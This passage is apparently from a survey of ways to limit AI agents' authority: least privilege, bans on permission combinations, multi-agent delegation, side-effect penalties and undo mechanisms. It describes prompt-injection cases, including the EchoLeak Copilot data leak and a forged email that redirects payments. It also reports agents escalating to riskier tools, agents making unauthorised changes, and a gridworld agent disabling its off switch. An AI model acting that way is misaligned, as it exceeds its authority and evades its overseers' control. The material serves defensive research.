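| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 5.7% | 5.0% | 0.9% | 3.9% | 30.7% |
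| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 5.5% | 3.9% | 1.7% | 5.5% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 50.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 11.9% | 20.0% |

The labels worked because of the privilege information in them. When the researchers added a label of the same form with the tool's typical response time, no model improved and two became significantly worse. Privilege labels still had most of their effect on the two models tested when random numbers replaced 30% of the costs. This tolerance helps when labels are slightly wrong, but it also suggests that a model would follow a falsified label.

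The "too early" columns overstate how well the labels work. On most models, labels alone mainly delayed the use of riskier tools. The agent tried each standard tool once, got three temporary errors and then used a riskier tool, which the benchmark's main measure doesn't count. Adding the instruction, which recommends retrying at the same level of privilege, led more agents to try a standard tool again and succeed. Even under the best conditions, fewer than a third of the tasks ended safely on five of the eight models.

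Agents seem to use riskier tools mostly because other tools fail. When nothing failed, the two smaller Qwen models used a riskier tool in only 8.1% and 6.1% of scenarios. An operator might therefore gain as much by making the safe tools reliable as by restricting the dangerous ones. When tools failed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaved differently from the other models. It usually tried each standard tool once, then stopped and reported the problem, often saying that it had deliberately avoided the more powerful tools. This counts as not completing the task, although many operators would prefer it.

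These numbers depend heavily on the set-up. The original study reported 55.9% for the small model Llama-3.1-8B, while Parkinson and colleagues measured 12.9%, partly because in their runs the model often responded to errors by calling nonexistent tools. The tools and their failures were simulated, each scenario offered only six tools, and the costs separated standard from riskier tools perfectly. A real agent may have hundreds of tools whose dangers overlap. ToolPrivBench also leaves out such cases, because its reviewers discarded scenarios where it was unclear which tool had more privilege.

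#### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose *elastic least privilege*, which combines a visible budget with enforced limits on permissions. An agent normally holds a small baseline of permissions and can borrow more for a limited time, up to a boundary set by its owner. Borrowing draws on a budget that refills gradually, and more powerful permissions use more of it. The proposed weights are 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. When the loan expires or the budget runs out, the agent returns to its baseline.

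A ceiling rules out certain combinations entirely. One such rule forbids an agent from having untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send information out or change things, all in the same session. The price of further permissions rises as the agent gets closer to breaking the rule. If φ is the share of the forbidden combination that the agent already has, the price is multiplied by

s = 1 / (1 − φ)

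The multiplier is 1.5 with one of the three elements (φ = 1/3) and 3 with two. The agent cannot get the third element.

Giving up a permission does not reset this count, because the agent may remember what it read. Suppose the warehouse agent reads a confidential price list and then gives up access to it. It has still seen sensitive data, so it cannot both read suppliers' emails and reply to them until it starts a new session with an empty memory. This rule covers a risk that ordinary permissions miss, but it is awkward for an agent that mostly negotiates prices by email. The company would have to split the work between sessions and decide what information may pass between them.

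Nobody has yet tested elastic least privilege. The experiment with labels suggests that many models would respond to visible prices, at least by trying lower-priced tools first. Earlier schemes of this kind were meant for employees, who had a reason to save their budget because overspending could lead to an audit. The threat of an audit doesn't deter an agent, so Parkinson and colleagues would have the service that issues its credentials enforce the budget, even if the agent ignores the prices.

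## How separate permissions combine into wider effects

Suppose the warehouse company has cut its agent's permissions to the minimum. The agent can email only the thirty suppliers and still has no connection to the loading doors. One supplier delivers before the warehouse staff arrive, so its drivers are allowed to use the hand switch. The agent could tell this supplier that a repair crew is coming at seven and ask for the driver to leave the doors open. Each permission has a good reason, but if the driver believes the message, the two together put the open doors within the agent's actual scope.

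A reviewer who considers permissions one at a time will miss effects that come from combining them. Computer scientists began studying this problem in the 1970s and found that a computer can check for such effects only in fairly simple permission systems.

### Whether a right can ever reach someone

An access matrix records who may currently do what. Most systems also have rules for changing the matrix, such as a rule that the owner of a file may let anyone else read it. The *safety question* is whether any sequence of permitted changes could give a given party a particular right.

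*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) studies how rights can spread in a very general kind of system, where a matrix records which rights each user holds. Each rule checks whether certain rights are present in the matrix and, if so, makes some basic changes, such as adding or deleting a right or creating a new user or file. Owners are often supposed to share rights, so testing whether a right can spread is only useful after removing trusted parties from the matrix. The test then shows whether the right could still spread without their help.

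Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer the safety question for every system. Their proof builds a permission system that imitates a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape:

- Each cell of the tape becomes a user. Each user "owns" the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
- The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the user has over itself.
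- One more right marks which cell the machine is reading and what state the machine is in.
- Each step of the machine becomes a rule that checks these rights and changes them. When the machine reaches new tape, the rule creates a new user.

The right that stands for the machine's final state appears in the matrix only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that always answered the safety question could therefore tell whether any program will finish, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

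Someone can still prove that a particular system is safe, and Harrison and colleagues wrote that their result "should not dampen the spirits" of people who verify operating systems. Real computers also have limited memory, so the question of whether a system is safe can be answered in principle. But even for systems that never create new users or files, this question is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate (polynomial) amount of memory. The time needed to answer it probably grows exponentially with the size of the matrix.

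Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman did find an algorithm for systems in which each rule makes only one basic change. They considered such systems too restrictive to be realistic, because a rule can't create a file and make someone its owner in the same step. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later found an error in the 1976 proof of how hard this restricted case is to compute.

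### A permission system simple enough to check

In the same year, Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, warned that simple protection rules can interact in very complex ways. They also presented a system that a computer can check quickly. It became known as the take-grant model, and Bishop, in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, describes it as a diagram in which arrows represent rights. Only four rules can change the diagram:

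- *Take.* If A has the take right over B, A can copy any right that B has.
- *Grant.* If A has the grant right over B, A can give B any right that A has.
- *Create.* A can create a new party or object and have any rights over it.
- *Remove.* A can give up its own rights.

Even these rules have surprising consequences. Suppose that only a purchasing agent can make payments, and that it has the take right over a maintenance agent. Rights seem to flow in one direction, towards the purchasing agent. But if the two cooperate, they can send a right the other way:

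1. The maintenance agent creates a folder and has take and grant rights over it.
2. The purchasing agent takes the grant right over the folder from the maintenance agent.
3. The purchasing agent grants the folder the right to make payments.
4. The maintenance agent takes that right from the folder.

Active parties that cooperate can share all their rights if take or grant arrows connect them, whichever way the arrows point. Rights can also cross from one group of connected parties to another through passive objects, such as folders, if the arrows linking the groups form one of a few patterns. To answer the safety question, a program only needs to look for these connections in the current diagram. This takes time proportional to the size of the diagram, even though the parties may keep creating new objects forever.

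A company can check thousands of permissions if the rules for passing them on are few and fixed, but it may be unable to check a smaller number if the rules are more flexible. AI agents tend to make the rules more flexible, because they may install tools, write scripts that run later and ask users for more access. To know an agent's limits, an operator has to forbid some of these actions or make them follow simple rules.

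An analyst using only the four rules would still miss the problem with the doors, because the driver never gives the agent any right. Bishop also describes a second set of rules, which cover how information passes between parties. One covers a mailbox that one party can write to and another can read, which lets information pass between them although neither gains a right. With these rules, an analyst could establish that the agent's message can reach the driver, but not whether the driver will act on it.

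### The rule of two

Instead of tracing every route, an operator can ban a few combinations that are known to be dangerous. The best-known rule of this kind is Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). Like the ceiling in elastic least privilege, it allows an agent at most two of three properties within a session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
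- It can change the state of things or communicate with the outside.

If a task requires all three, the agent should not work autonomously, and a person or another reliable check should approve its actions.

*Securing Agentic AI* (2026) describes EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed a specially written email to make Copilot send out sensitive information without the user doing anything. The attack required Copilot to be able to read a stranger's email, access confidential material and send that material out, so removing any one of these abilities would have stopped it.

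The warehouse agent has all three properties when it negotiates prices by email. If the company doesn't want to split that work between sessions, it could have a person approve everything the agent sends. Meta also allows an agent to switch from one pair of properties to another within a session if the switch breaks an attack path. For example, an agent could browse the web, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens any internal system.

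One of the permitted pairs, untrusted input and the power to change things, is questionable because an agent with both can do harm without any private data. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), whose earlier warning about a "lethal trifecta" helped to inspire the rule, raises this objection in *New prompt injection papers*. If an agent only reads suppliers' emails and sets the thermostat, a malicious email could still get it to thaw the peas. The rule would cover this agent if the company classed the thermostat as a sensitive system, but the company would have to recognise the danger first. Meta also warns that the rule is not sufficient protection against an agent's mistakes or excessive privileges.

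Memory lets what an agent reads in one session affect later sessions. If the agent saves an instruction from a supplier's email in its notes on Monday, the instruction can affect a session on Tuesday in which the agent reads no emails.

#### Testing bans on combinations

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) extends the idea to any list of prohibited combinations. Software outside the model records what happens during a session and refuses any action that would complete a combination on the list. To test this without depending on whether the model could be tricked, Muruaga inserted the attacker's action directly after the agent's first legitimate one. In the four settings of the AgentDojo benchmark, attacks that send private data out succeeded 75% to 100% of the time without the system and never with it.

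Many harmful acts take only one step, so there is no combination to ban. For these, Muruaga's system compares each action with the task description the user supplied at the start. This reduced the success rate of attacks classed as destruction from 38.6% to 4.0%, and of those classed as manipulation from 90.5% to 12.1%. It also reduced the rate at which agents completed their legitimate tasks, by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another. Some loss is expected because the software works with types of action. If it bans reading confidential data and then sending an email, it will also block an email that contains nothing confidential.

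The figure of zero applies only to combinations on the list. Muruaga's proof that no prohibited outcome can occur assumes the list is complete, and it doesn't cover an attacker who works across several sessions.

### Permissions spread over several agents

Suppose the company divides its purchasing between three agents. The first approves new suppliers, the second records orders, and the third pays approved suppliers for recorded orders. Dividing duties like this is an old defence against fraud. No one or two of these agents can send money to a fake supplier, but all three can if the first approves the supplier, the second records an order that nobody placed, and the third pays for it. Someone who reviewed the agents one at a time or in pairs would find nothing wrong. The fraud could happen without the agents conspiring, because an outsider could mislead the first two with forged documents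 and the third would then pay as usual.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that two agents can together reach a forbidden outcome that neither can reach alone. The proof needs only one rule with two conditions, where each agent satisfies one of them. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. For example, *Detecting Cascade Vulnerability in Linear Time* (2000) is about computers that have each passed a security review but can leak data when connected in a network.

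Spera's method starts with a list of rules of the form "these functions together make that one possible". A program applies the rules to everything the agents can do, adds whatever becomes possible, and repeats until nothing new appears. This is fast, partly because agents in the model never lose a function. A simple arrow diagram would miss the fake supplier, because each arrow means that one function is enough by itself to make another possible.

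Spera also examined 900 records of tasks from two public benchmarks. Of those that used several tools, 42.6% included a step that needed several earlier results at once, so such joint dependencies are evidently common in ordinary work. The figure doesn't measure how many of them could be dangerous, and the method finds only combinations whose rules somebody has written down.

#### Least autonomy

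Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, tries to find risky combinations from the structure of a company and its agents' permissions. Least privilege limits what each agent may access. *Least autonomy* also limits what might happen if an agent's permissions combine with those of other agents it can influence. The method has four main steps:

1. Arrange the company's resources in a tree of divisions and departments. The distance between two actions is 2^−(2D+1), where D is the depth in the tree of the smallest unit that contains both resources, multiplied by a sensitivity factor from 1 to 2. Actions in distant parts of the company are therefore far apart.
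2. Draw an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something that the second reads, or if the two can exchange messages. Keep only the arrows where the greatest distance between the agents' relevant actions is at least θ, a threshold that the company chooses.
3. Follow the arrows, and add to each agent's permissions those of every agent it could influence.
4. Look for agents that can influence another agent whose access they approve, agents that can influence the one that approves their own access, and connected agents whose permissions span areas that the company wants to keep apart.

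The company must also limit how widely each agent's combined permissions spread, and must explicitly approve every arrow.

In one of Parisel's examples, a requesting agent puts evidence in a queue, and a deciding agent reads the queue to decide whether to release a resource the first agent wants. Both have fairly narrow permissions, but the requesting agent can shape the evidence behind the decision. The requesting agent can also write a report in the finance department, and the deciding agent can read a policy in engineering. The two departments belong to the same division, which is one level below the top of the tree, so D = 1. The sensitivity factor is 1.75, which gives a distance of 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.219. Parisel sets the threshold θ at exactly this value, so the arrow stays and the method flags the pair.

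The example also shows a weakness in the measure, because the distance comes from the finance report and the engineering policy and does not depend on the queue through which the influence would pass. If the company set θ at 0.22, it would get no warning, although the requesting agent would have just as much influence. If both agents worked only in finance, the distance could not exceed 2 × 1/32, or about 0.06, so this threshold would miss every such scheme within a single department, where a good deal of fraud takes place.

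Parisel lists further limitations. The method assigns zero distance between reading a file and deleting it, because both concern the same resource. It ignores the order and timing of actions, and its sensitivity labels cover confidentiality and integrity but not physical safety or financial loss. Parisel has so far applied the method only to one invented company. At this stage, it is more useful as a way to choose which pairs of agents a person should examine than as a test that a company can pass.

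### Delegation to sub-agents

A map of permissions may also become outdated if agents start sub-agents while they work. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) evaluated multi-agent systems, assuming that an attacker can hijack the model. A default set-up failed against all four main threats to delegation. Three of four popular frameworks for building agents included no confinement, and the fourth included only partial confinement.

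The confused deputy problem can also arise between agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), describes how an agent that lacks a permission can ask another agent that has it to act on its behalf. The second agent tends to assume that somebody has authorised the request. In some systems, the first agent can launch a new agent that has the missing permission.

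The usual remedy is to shrink authority at each delegation. In Muruaga's system, software outside the agents works out a sub-agent's scope S from its parent's scope and its role:

S(sub-agent) = S(parent) ⊓ S(role)

The symbol ⊓ means that the sub-agent gets only the permissions that appear on both sides and is bound by the prohibitions on either side. For example, if the parent can read prices and orders, and the role covers orders and stock, the sub-agent can read only orders. Whatever the parent has already used of its budget also counts against the sub-agent. Muruaga proves that under these rules, the set of resources a compromised agent could affect never grows from one step of the chain to the next.

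An older theoretical argument supports this remedy. Bishop describes a class of systems in which a child never has more rights than its parent and different types of party cannot create one another in a circle. For these systems, an algorithm can answer the safety question.

However, influence can travel back up the chain of delegation. Parisel treats every message channel between agents as two-way, because even a sub-agent that only takes orders sends back results. Suppose a sub-agent is only permitted to read suppliers' emails. A forged email leads it to report that a supplier has a new bank account, and its parent, which can make payments, sends the money there. This happens even though the sub-agent was correctly given less authority than its parent. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend keeping two diagrams, one of who gave authority to whom and one of where information came from,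 and consulting both before each action.

Sub-agents can also keep running after their parent agent has stopped, or keep using a permission after someone has withdrawn it mid-task. Reid and colleagues recommend that stopping an agent should also stop all its sub-agents, that agents should expire after a set time, and that software should check authorisation again at every privileged action.

They also recommend a cap on the number of sub-agents. Muruaga's theorem compares each sub-agent only with its parent. If a parent with 500 dollars left starts ten sub-agents, each could have a limit of 500 dollars and the theorem would still hold. Together the sub-agents could spend 5,000 dollars unless they all draw on the same account.

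### Totals over many copies

Limits on individual agents can add up to a large total even when the agents have no connection with one another. The daily limits in the 10,000 warehouses, for example, did not cap the combined losses. Similarly, if a company runs 10,000 purchasing agents and lets each spend 500 dollars a day, together they can spend 5 million dollars a day. Surapani and colleagues name limits on such totals as one of the two main unsolved problems in authorising agents.

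The risk from the agents' combined spending limit depends on whether they fail together. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents, and each has a one in a thousand chance of wasting its whole 500 dollars on any given day. If the failures are independent, about ten agents fail each day and the company loses about 5,000 dollars, hardly ever more than 15,000. If all the agents run the same model and a shared flaw makes them fail at once, the average loss is still 5,000 dollars a day, but the company loses 5 million dollars in a single day about once every three years.

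Using several different models helps less than one might expect. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

Some actions have a negligible effect when one agent takes them but a large effect when many copies of the agent do. An electricity grid can easily absorb the demand when one warehouse starts a 100-kilowatt compressor. If 10,000 agents start such compressors at the same moment, perhaps because they all react to the same drop in price, they add a gigawatt of demand, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

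#### Shared budgets

To limit total spending, the company could have all 10,000 agents draw on a single account with a limit of, say, 100,000 dollars a day. That limit would apply no matter how many copies the company ran. The software has to reserve the money before each purchase. Otherwise, two agents might both see the last 500 dollars in the account and both spend it.

With a shared budget, a few faulty agents could use up the money and leave the others unable to buy anything. The company can reduce this risk by also keeping the individual limits. Budgeting for things other than money is also hard. If 10,000 agents each send fifty emails a day, the company can easily count the 500,000 emails, but not how many people they mislead.

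The budget also covers only one company's agents. Thousands of companies may run the same model, and none of them can see what all the copies are doing. The model's developer might see more, at least when the copies run on its own servers, but it usually doesn't control the companies' accounts.

An analysis of permissions also stops at the boundary of what the company governs. Reid and colleagues warn that if a supplier uses an agent to deal with a company, that agent becomes part of the company's system, although the company doesn't govern it. The fish supplier that delivers to the warehouse early in the morning might use an agent to answer emails and write its drivers' instructions. A request to leave the doors open could then pass from the warehouse's agent to the supplier's, and the driver might be the first person to read it.

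## Penalties for side effects and limits on irreversible change

Permissions and bans on combinations stop only the harms that somebody has thought of. The warehouse company can forbid its agent to set the thermostat to +10 °C or to email the night watchman, but it can't list every action that could ruin the business. Some researchers have therefore tried to discourage change in general by using an *impact measure*, a formula that scores how much an agent's action changes the world, and reducing the agent's reward for large changes. Engineers have mostly taken a more practical approach, letting the agent change things but making sure somebody can undo the changes.

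### Scoring change against a baseline

Impact measures come from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent this total at each step:

r − β · d(s; s′)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the current state of the world, and s′ is a *baseline* state to compare it with. The *deviation measure* d quantifies how far apart the two states are, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

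The penalty also applies to changes that the task requires. An agent must break eggs to make an omelette, and the reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking them. If the agent could save two steps by walking through a vase, the small gain would not outweigh the penalty. A strict ban on irreversible changes would also rule out the omelette.

Krakovna and colleagues compare three baselines:

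- *Starting state:* the world as it was when the agent began.
- *Inaction:* the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since it began.
- *Stepwise inaction:* the world as it would be now if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

They also compare three deviation measures. Two of these use the reachability of state y from state x, written R(x; y). In a deterministic environment, R(x; y) is γ^N, where N is the smallest number of steps from x to y and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. If the agent can never get from x to y, R(x; y) is 0.

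- *Unreachability* is 1 − R(s; s′), the difficulty of getting back to the baseline.
- *Relative reachability* is (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0). The sum runs over all |S| states x of the world, so this is the average loss in how easily the agent can reach them. (It compares the agent's reachable set with the one it would have had at the baseline.)
- *Attainable utility* asks how well the agent could pursue other goals. It averages the change in the reward that the agent could collect if it dropped its task and pursued each of these auxiliary goals instead.

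The last measure comes from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, whose method is called *attainable utility preservation*, or AUP. An action a in state s earns

R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R(s, a) is the task reward and ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward for auxiliary goal i that the agent could collect by taking action a now and pursuing that goal from then on. Dividing by the second sum makes the penalty independent of the units the designer uses to score the goals.

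#### A file that an agent can archive or delete

Suppose an agent has to clear a folder that contains one customer list. It can move the list between the folder and an archive or permanently delete it from either place, and each action takes one step. Archiving and deleting both complete the task. The baseline state has the list still in the folder, and γ is 0.9.

| | Reachability of "in folder" | "In archive" | "Deleted" |
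|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| After archiving | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| After deleting | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Relative reachability counts only the losses in each column. Archiving gets a score of (0.1 + 0 + 0) / 3, or about 0.03, and deleting gets a score of (1 + 0.9 + 0) / 3, or about 0.63.

For AUP, suppose one auxiliary goal is worth a point for every step that ends with the list in the folder, and another is worth a point for every step that ends with it in the archive. If the agent does nothing now, it could collect 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 points for the folder goal, and 9 for the archive goal because it would start a step late. If it archives the list, it could collect 9 and 10. If it deletes the list, both are 0. The changes add up to 2 for archiving and 19 for deleting. Dividing these by 19, the total for doing nothing, gives penalties of 0.11 and 1.

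If clearing the folder is worth one point and λ is 0.67, the default in Turner and colleagues' experiments, archiving earns about 0.93 and deleting earns 0.33. The agent archives the list, although nobody told it that customer lists matter. If there were no archive, it would delete the list, because 0.33 is better than the 0 it gets for doing nothing, but with λ above 1 it would leave the folder alone.

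### Bad incentives in toy worlds

A poorly chosen baseline or deviation measure can make an agent's behaviour worse. Krakovna and colleagues showed this in gridworlds, tiny simulated worlds made of squares.

In one test environment, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, while the agent has the unrelated task of reaching a certain square. When the baseline was the starting state, agents with a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty took the sushi off the belt. Once the person has eaten the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains it, and the penalty counts this as a loss relative to the starting state. An agent with such a penalty would try to stop other people from making irreversible changes, including ones unrelated to its task. The inaction baseline removes this incentive, because the person would also have eaten the sushi if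 the agent had done nothing.

But the inaction baseline creates a different problem when the agent's task is to prevent something. In another world, a vase is about to fall off the end of the belt, and the agent gets a reward for lifting it off. In the inaction baseline the vase breaks, so every moment the vase stays intact after that counts as a deviation. With most of the penalties, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. The stepwise baseline prevents this because it penalizes the agent only once for lifting the vase, at the same moment the agent gets the reward.

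The unreachability measure has a different flaw in that it ignores the size of an effect. In a third world, a box blocks the agent's way. The agent can quickly push the box into a corner, where it stays stuck, or take a slightly longer route and push it to the side. Neither push can be reversed exactly, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. Unreachability is therefore at its maximum for both, so the agent takes the short route. Under the other two measures, it takes the longer one, because a box in a corner puts many more states out of reach.

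Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation (AUP) in five similar worlds, then changed one design choice at a time. They used 30 random auxiliary goals by default, but five were enough.

| Penalty | Box | Person in the way | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP (stepwise baseline, looks ahead) | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
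| AUP without looking ahead | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, only losses count | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

In the off-switch world, somebody will shut the agent down after two steps unless it disables the switch. The agent passes if it leaves the switch alone and never finishes its task. An agent that has been shut down can't pursue any goal, so disabling the switch increases what it can attain compared with doing nothing. A measure that counts only losses misses this increase. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalises gains as well, which gives the agent a reason to accept being switched off.

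In the same world, the penalty is far too small unless the agent looks more than one step ahead. With γ at 0.996, staying on forever is worth 250 points under an auxiliary goal that rewards being on. If the agent does nothing for one step, it can still disable the switch on the next, so doing nothing now appears to be worth 249 points. The penalty for disabling the switch is then only 1 instead of 250. Agents that compared the results of several idle steps in a row took the shutdown into account and received nearly the full penalty.

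### SafeLife

In worlds this small, a computer can learn the value of every state. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test based on John Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. Patterns can grow chaotically, and an agent can disrupt them just by walking past. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli trained SafeLife agents to build grey patterns or remove red ones, and measured the damage to green patterns, which the task reward ignored.

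In these experiments, AUP used a single auxiliary goal. A small neural network, trained on views from random exploration, compressed what the agent saw into one number, and the auxiliary goal was to make that number large. The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm without the penalty.

| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
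| Build, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build, with new cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |

Surprisingly, one arbitrary goal was enough to protect green cells. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying patterns makes most goals harder to achieve, so almost any goal can be used to detect the damage. A simpler penalty, which counted how many cells differed from the start, limited side effects well when nothing else moved. When new cells appeared at random, the agent with this penalty wandered and usually earned no reward.

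The results still depended on the settings. When the researchers generated the auxiliary goal by a cruder random method, side effects fell only slightly on three of the four tasks. When they set the penalty too high, the agent stopped moving. The penalty shapes only what the agent eventually learns, so the agent can do serious damage while it is still learning.

### Tests on language-model agents

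An office agent has no list of possible states, and nobody can calculate what it could attain from each one. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of the AUP penalty but replace the auxiliary goals with the opinions of other models. Each overseer i gives every available action a score q, and the penalty for an action a is

Σ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|

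where a₀ is a cautious default action. They tested this on text adventure games with moral choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the roughly five options at each step for matters such as harm and honesty. The games had no option to do nothing, so the default was the option with the fewest ethical violations.

The weight of the penalty adjusts itself. After each step it changes by η(ℓ − α), where ℓ is the harm observed, α is the rate of harm that the operator will tolerate and η is the step size. If α is 0.15 and η is 0.1, a violation (ℓ = 1) raises the weight by 0.085 and a harmless step lowers it by 0.015. The increases and decreases balance when about 15% of steps are violations. In one game, the results were:

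| Setting | Violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the default action | 0% | 35.0 |

The mildest penalty did not reduce the player's reward, while the strictest reduced it by more than a quarter. But the weight rises only after something has gone wrong, which is too late if a single failure would be disastrous. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method does not suit extremely rare catastrophes. The method also no longer measures change in the world, so an action that alters a great deal receives no penalty if none of the overseers sees anything unusual in it.

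*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures how often language-model agents cause side effects when no such penalty is applied. It gives 11 models 201 harmless tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and specifies which changes the user has authorised for each task. Software compares these with the changes the agent made. For example, an agent told to answer a customer's email about an outage may also comment on an internal ticket about it without being asked.

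Agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. About half of the affected runs had effects outside the organisation, such as an email to a customer. Much of the total came from ambiguous requests, such as one to forward an email when two have the same subject. The benchmark counts any change made in response to an ambiguous request as unauthorised, because the agent should have asked first. On clear requests, only 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change.

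Instructing agents to confirm before they act reduced unauthorised changes by 52% to 71% in the three models tested, but the share of goals achieved fell by 13 to 17 percentage points.

### Objections to impact measures

Relative reachability depends heavily on how the designer divides the world into states. Suppose a server holds ten files, each either intact or permanently deleted, giving 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. Without discounting, the penalty for deleting k files is the share of all states that becomes unreachable, 1 − 2^(−k). The penalty is 0.5 for the first deletion but only 0.999 for all ten together, and the tenth adds just 0.001. An agent that has already deleted nine files therefore has almost no reason to spare the last. AUP with one auxiliary goal per file would penalize each deletion equally, but somebody has to choose the goals. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different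 weights, perhaps learned from human feedback, which would help with files that people remember to value. Neither method penalizes a change that the description of states leaves out, such as a supplier's loss of trust in the company.

Turner and colleagues reply that the goals don't have to be the right ones, because the same kinds of damage make most goals harder to achieve. Their experiments support this for broken objects and trapped boxes. The claim is less clearly true for harms that barely affect the agent's own options, such as leaking a customer list.

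The stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it breaks, the baseline also has the vase on the belt, so the agent isn't penalized for the breakage. Krakovna and colleagues solve this by comparing two futures, one with the agent's latest action and one without it, and assuming the agent stays idle afterwards in both. This requires a model that predicts those futures. The researchers had a perfect one for their gridworlds, but nobody has one for the replies to an email.

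Doing nothing can also be a dangerous baseline. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent driving along a winding road would crash if it did nothing for a moment. The penalty measures change relative to that crash, so the agent is not penalized for spilling coffee over the seats. "Keep following the road" would be a better baseline, but it applies only to driving, and the aim was a measure that works for any task.

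The most practical difficulty is that useful work sometimes requires large changes. An agent that moves a company to new accounting software has to alter nearly every record. A penalty heavy enough to prevent damage might also prevent the move, while one light enough to allow the move might let the agent delete the only backup, which is a much smaller change. Krakovna and colleagues chose the penalty's weight, β, by trying eight values and keeping the one that scored best on a hidden measure that already counted the side effects, which an operator would not have. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a heavy penalty and reducing it until the agent does something useful. This is sensible, but it works only if the useful change is penalized less than the harmful ones.

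Even a perfect penalty would not limit what an agent can change. It makes the agent less likely to make large changes, but the agent can still make them if training did not work as intended or if someone hijacks it. Krakovna and colleagues also note that computing reachability between all pairs of states is impossible outside toy worlds.

### Undo, staging and damage confinement

Few operators train their own models, so most could not add a penalty to the training reward, but they can make many of an agent's changes reversible. In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that people should often check the results of an agent's actions afterwards instead of approving each command beforehand, because a result is easier to judge than the code that produces it. This is safe only if people can undo the result or the possible damage is small.

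GoEX is software that carries out a language model's actions and can undo them in two ways. In the first, the model writes a second command that should reverse the action, such as deleting a message it has just posted. GoEX can try both commands on a copy of the files, or on a small mock database, to check whether the second reverses the first. This takes little computing power, but the model may write the wrong command. In the second, GoEX uses the database's own transactions, which keep a change provisional until the user commits it or rolls it back. For files, it uses the version-control program Git. These methods are more reliable but slower, and Git restores only files inside the folder it tracks.

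Later systems take more precautions before an action takes effect. A command that deletes a database also destroys the information needed to restore it, so every tool in *CoAgent* (2026) has a preparation step that saves a copy. *Cordon* (2026) has the agent work on a shadow copy and holds outgoing messages in an outbox. It checks the whole sequence of actions before updating the real data and releasing the messages.

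Once a step has taken effect, an agent can only compensate for it, as when the warehouse agent cancels an order it has already placed. *POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that do this. SagaLLM plans a compensating action for each step of a task in advance and, if something fails, runs these actions in reverse order. STRATUS has a separate undo agent that keeps a stack of executed actions. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that compensation is itself an action, so it may require permissions and can fail. For example, a supplier may refuse to cancel the order.

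Mechanisms for rolling back an agent's changes are still uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep memory and other state over time, found that only 27 of 435 works included one.

#### How much an agent's tools can undo

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts actions into five classes and provisionally classifies 536 tools from 20 collections that agents can connect to. The examples below are from the warehouse.

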